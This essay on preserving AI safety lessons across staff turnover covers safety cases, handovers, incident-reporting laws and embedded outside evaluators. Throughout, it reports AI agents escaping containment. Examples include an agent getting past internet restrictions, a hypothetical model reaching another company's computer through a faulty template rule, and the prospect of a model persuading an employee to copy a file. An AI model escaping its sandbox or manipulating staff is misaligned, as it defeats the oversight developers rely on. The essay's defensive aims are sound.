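A team therefore shouldn't be able to delete a test on its own when that test is delaying its launch. The developer could require a written reason and the approval of somebody who isn't working on the launch. Even if nobody remembers the original incident, the developer could check that a test still works by deliberately opening the boundary it covers in a harmless environment and seeing whether the test fails.

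### Putting the reason beside the rule

A launch review can outlast the people who designed it, but its checklist usually lists the rules without the reasons for them. The simplest remedy is to write each reason next to its rule: "Confirm isolation from inside the container, because a check from the host doesn't test the model's route." The colleague who shortened that check to save time would then have known what the shorter version missed.

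The US Navy's Naval Reactors programme, which is responsible for the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers, documents the history of the reasoning behind every technical requirement, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. The Board contrasted the programme's ways of retaining knowledge with NASA's.

A safety case can link the reasons to the launch decision by setting out the whole argument that a system is safe. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Suppose a developer claims that a model can't reach the internet during a test. The safety case would divide this claim into smaller ones and give the evidence for each and the assumptions behind it, such as that all the model's tools run inside the container. If somebody later adds a browsing tool that runs on a separate machine, a reader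 can see that this assumption is now false and which claims depend on it.

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, eight days after an agent got past the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI wrote that it should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its actions. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because the new complexity at each level of AI capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the later use of models. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

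An organization can produce a safety case without thinking hard about safety. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that it was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, much as NASA had reasoned about foam. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of reorganization and cost cutting at the Ministry of Defence for weakening its oversight of airworthiness.

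Outside reviewers can catch a weak argument. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the level of detail in the questions. Without this review, a later employee might have treated the conclusion as settled.

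The public can read the rules a developer has set itself in its published safety framework, but the developer can rewrite them. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three policies set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate, and METR noted that the companies might update their policies as they learned more.

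Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it rewrote its policy and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change was deliberate rather than a result of forgetting, and there is a reasonable argument that a pause by one developer does little good if its rivals continue. Anybody can see what Anthropic dropped because the old version was public, whereas a developer can change an internal rule without outsiders knowing.

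California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act makes these changes easier to follow. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a safety framework. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, though the law can't ensure that the justification is candid. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit this law and the EU's rules. A legal duty also survives a reorganization, since someone at the company must take it over if the responsible team disappears.

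### Handovers, debriefs and long terms

Several people should know each lesson, and at least one of them should work on another team. Under the earlier assumptions about turnover and joint exits, three people on the same team have a 12% chance of all leaving within two years. If one of the three works on another team and leaves independently of the others, the chance falls to about 6%. That person also needs to do some of the work, because reading about a boundary failure doesn't give someone the know-how that comes from looking for one.

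The best evidence on handovers comes from hospitals. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) studied 10,740 patient admissions at nine hospitals before and after doctors adopted a structured end-of-shift handover. The departing doctor said how ill each patient was, what remained to be done and what might go wrong, and the arriving doctor repeated the main points. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%.

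The study had no separate control group. Doctors also usually discover a misunderstood handover within hours, whereas an engineer who takes over a suspicion about a browsing tool may not need it for two years. Still, the doctors handed over what might go wrong as well as unfinished tasks, and safety teams are likely to lose that kind of unresolved concern when they break up. A developer could require each concern to have a named new owner who has explained it back to the previous owner. Ideally, the two would also work together for a few weeks, although that isn't possible when somebody leaves suddenly.

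Exit interviews preserve few lessons because they usually cover why somebody is leaving and very little of what she knows. Everett Spain and Boris Groysberg found in *Making Exit Interviews Count* (2016) that many companies either don't analyse the answers or don't share them with managers who could act on them. The US Army has a more useful approach. It interviews departing commanders about the problems they faced and makes the interviews available to their successors. Even so, an employee who leaves in anger may not want to help, and a departing engineer can't know which details somebody will need later.

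Debriefs soon after an incident avoid some of these problems, because people still remember the wrong theories they tried and have less reason to hold back. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli (2013) pooled 46 samples in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average. This is good evidence that people learn from discussing what they have just done, but much weaker evidence on whether a successor learns from reading the notes.

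Officials who serve long terms keep their knowledge in the organization for longer. The director of Naval Reactors serves for eight years, while the chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serves for one. The Columbia Board admired the naval programme's record of no reactor accidents, but the director's long term is only one possible reason for it. The programme also trains its people constantly and controls its own technical standards.

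Someone who took an eight-year post of this kind at OpenAI in late 2018 would have started before the company released GPT-2 and would only now be leaving. She would remember the reason for nearly every safety rule, but might also defend rules written for chatbots long after the company had moved on to agents. *In Praise of Organizational Forgetting* (Easterby-Smith and Lyles, 2011) suggests rotating staff regularly because it helps an organization forget. A term of three or four years, with a deputy who stays when the head leaves, might be a reasonable compromise.

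### Why few people use lessons databases

NASA put many of its lessons into a searchable database, the Lessons Learned Information System. In 2002, the US General Accounting Office found that NASA's managers did not routinely collect or share lessons and often did not know about lessons from other parts of the agency. Managers said they lacked the time, and some thought NASA was intolerant of mistakes. Ten years later, NASA's Inspector General found that managers still rarely consulted the system or contributed to it, although agency rules required both. Some called it outdated, hard to use and short of material relevant to their projects.

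People had little incentive to write good entries, which take time and may embarrass the writer's team, while the benefit goes to a stranger years later. That stranger also has to suspect that a relevant lesson exists before searching for it. An engineer who believes her test environment is isolated has no reason to look up "containment failures".

People may also be unable to find a record after the person who filed it leaves. Easterby-Smith and Lyles describe a storage room at the glassmaker Pilkington where the barcode on each box identified who had deposited it, but nobody had recorded what was inside. To find anything, employees had to know what the depositor had worked on, and that person might have left years before.

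The space launch industry's failure was more surprising because the industry had acted thoroughly on a lesson. In May 1986, a Delta rocket carrying a weather satellite broke up after a wire rubbed against its structure and caused short circuits that shut down the main engine. According to The Space Review's *All things old are new again*, special teams then inspected the wiring of existing rockets and found much to criticize. Engineers tested how rubbing affects different kinds of insulation and developed new procedures and tools to protect wiring before launch.

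In August 1998, a Titan rocket broke up after chafed wiring briefly cut power to its guidance system. NASA had launched the Delta and the Air Force the Titan, and different companies had built them. These organizations may not have passed the lesson on well. Or the lesson may have prevented most wiring faults, since good procedures can make such faults rare without eliminating them. An investigator choosing between these explanations would need to know how often inspectors found damaged wires between the two accidents, and whether the Titan's crews had followed the new procedures.

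The Space Review puts much of the blame for repeated launch failures on dependence on veterans, who were supposed to speak up when a younger engineer proposed something that had already failed. It mainly complains that nobody wrote the lessons down. That fits several of its examples better than the wiring case, in which people had written procedures. SpaceX lost its second Falcon 1 rocket because propellant sloshed in its tanks, about 51 years after the same problem had destroyed a Jupiter missile. Yet SpaceX avoided a problem that had destroyed a Delta 3 only a few years before the Falcon 1's first launch, by using fuel in place of separate hydraulic fluid. The article suggests that people still remembered the recent failure.

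A developer should probably bring old lessons to its staff instead of waiting for them to search. By 2003, Naval Reactors had taught the lessons of *Challenger* to more than 5,000 of its people, although the accident did not involve submarines. An AI developer could show an engineer the relevant incident reports whenever she copies an old test environment. It should show only one or two, because she will ignore a list of 40.

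### Lessons kept by outsiders

Records kept outside a company survive its reorganizations, and other companies can learn from them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

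In 1976, the US government started a confidential system for reporting near misses in aviation. NASA runs it instead of the aviation regulator, so pilots have less reason to fear punishment for reporting a mistake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the airlines and their regulator, preserves the lessons of accidents. It publishes much of the evidence along with its conclusions, and tracks each safety recommendation until the recipient acts on it or refuses. The Board can't force anyone to comply, but its tracking makes it hard for a new airline manager to drop a recommendation unnoticed.

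AI has no comparable body. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days at OpenAI's offices and ended up with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Their report is still the best public record of the attack, but it may have gaps that later investigators can't fill once the people involved have moved on.

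Developers publish some of their own results in system cards, and public incident databases collect failures reported in the press. Both help outsiders notice that a failure has happened before. They are less useful for finding out why it happened, because system cards omit many internal discussions and journalists rarely learn the technical cause. Mistakes can also persist, as with the OECD's incorrect entry about OpenAI's Preparedness team.

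Incident-reporting laws could help preserve lessons that would otherwise be lost. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the authorities. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

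These laws preserve lessons for governments more than for other developers. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the annual summaries it will produce from 2027 must combine and anonymize them. An engineer could learn from a summary that several models had escaped from tests, but not that a rule for software updates had let one escape. Some secrecy is necessary, but the state could publish the causes of incidents once developers have fixed the weaknesses.

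A developer also has to recognize an incident and judge it serious enough to report. California's attorney general has said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim, and the parties may disagree about what counts as an incident. If the number is roughly right, the public knows the causes of very few of these incidents.

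Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The body could pass warnings between developers much faster than a court case or an annual summary could, if its members were willing to tell rivals about their near misses.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators can see records that developers won't publish and remember them after the developer's own staff have left. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR staff employee-like access, and said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists what remains off limits. A month later, OpenAI agreed to narrower terms with its evaluators, including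 those in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Arrangement | People or time | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Apollo must have OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof of anything it learns from employees |
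| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models and selected tests, with further access at OpenAI's discretion | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Even the broadest access doesn't guarantee a useful public record. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate worry, especially if faster development is itself dangerous. But a reader in 2030 will have METR's conclusions without most of the reasons for them.

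METR could disclose that redactions had been made and list important evidence it could not discuss. Apollo and Transluce have similar rights at OpenAI. Transluce will also give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This may be the agreement's best protection against forgetting, because the committee sits outside the research organization and can keep the report when teams merge. The committee still needs members who will reread the report when a similar problem comes up.

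The current projects mostly examine models, tests and monitoring. thezvi objects that none of OpenAI's four evaluators is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check might do more to preserve lessons than another test of a model. An evaluator could take ten corrections that OpenAI promised after earlier incidents and find out which are still in force, who is responsible for each one, and whether that person knows the reason for it.

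Evaluators need to return regularly because a team that stays for six weeks may find a broken test but can't observe what happens after the next reorganization. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, which would let Transluce compare its new findings with those from the pilot.

Evaluators also go through turnover and reorganization. METR began as part of another nonprofit, took its present name in December 2023 and appointed a new executive director the following April. Its publication list still goes back to June 2023, so a record of its earlier work survived the name change. METR has also hired Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI has dismissed Tomek Korbak, who worked with him on that investigation.

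Because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, an organization that criticizes one of them too sharply might not be invited back. Government institutes don't depend on invitations in the same way, but they are vulnerable too. CAISI, for example, was told to stop publishing assessments. It is probably safest for several organizations to keep copies, including at least one that neither the company nor the current administration can replace.

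### When it is better to forget

Keeping every lesson would eventually make a developer slower and perhaps less safe. Staff would spend time on checks for systems that no longer exist, and a long list of minor rules would distract them from the few important rules.

*Remembrance of Things Past?* (Pablo Martin de Holan and Nelson Phillips, 2004), a study of hotels in Cuba, distinguishes accidental forgetting from deliberate forgetting, and losing established knowledge from losing something an organization has only just learned. An organization may need to discard an old way of working before a new one can take hold. For example, an AI team might need to give up testing only a model's final answer before it starts examining every action the model takes.

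Easterby-Smith and Lyles argue that companies worry too much about retaining knowledge. They say that focusing on what senior staff know can crowd out newcomers' ideas, and that forgetting can make outdated practices easier to abandon. But they also acknowledge that managers may use forgetting to escape responsibility for mistakes, particularly if they change jobs before the consequences appear.

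The argument is more convincing for business strategy than for rare accidents, because a company will probably notice a lost sales method that worked well much sooner than a lost containment check.

A sensible compromise is to give every rule a review date but no automatic expiry date. At the review, someone who knows the original incident or has read the report on it decides whether the danger still exists. If not, staff can delete the rule and keep a short note explaining why, in case the developer returns to the old technology. If nobody can explain the rule, the developer should look for the reason before deleting it, though this will sometimes take time and show that there was never a good one.

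### The network boundary again

Suppose the developer in the invented case had done these things in the week after its model reached another company's computer. The engineer who found the cause would have recorded an interview while she still remembered the two wrong theories and which other templates contained the faulty update rule. Each template would have gone on a list with an owner and a deadline. An engineer from another team would have repaired one while she watched, so that someone outside the containment team had also done the work.

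The checklist line now includes the reason for checking from inside the container. The automated test links to the incident report. Once a month, someone opens the boundary in a harmless environment to confirm that the test fails when it should. A strong model spends some time each week trying to escape the container while a separate system records its traffic. The safety case lists the assumption that all of the model's tools run inside the container.

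A year later, the engineer resigns and management merges the containment team into a larger group. The power to stop a run doesn't pass to the head of a product, because the rules give it to a named safety post outside the product groups. The engineer spends her last two weeks with her successor, who explains each open concern back to her. He won't have all her know-how, but he knows that three templates still need repair and whom to ask about them.

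The following year, a product team adds a browsing tool that runs on a separate machine. The form for changing a test environment requires the team to review the safety case's assumptions, and a reviewer sees that one is no longer true. If the reviewer misses it, the model that tries to escape each week may use the new tool and leave a trace in the network records. An outside evaluator might notice the gap on its next visit.

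The developer might spend two or three weeks of staff time on this in the first month, and a few hours at each later change. That seems reasonable for a failure that let a model into another company's systems, but it would be far too much for every minor bug. The next model might still escape in a way the team never considered, such as by persuading an employee to copy a file.

A manager could still skip the check to launch on Friday, but he would have to enter his name and reason beside a description of the earlier escape. If another model then escaped, investigators would know that the company had remembered the lesson and that he had overridden it.
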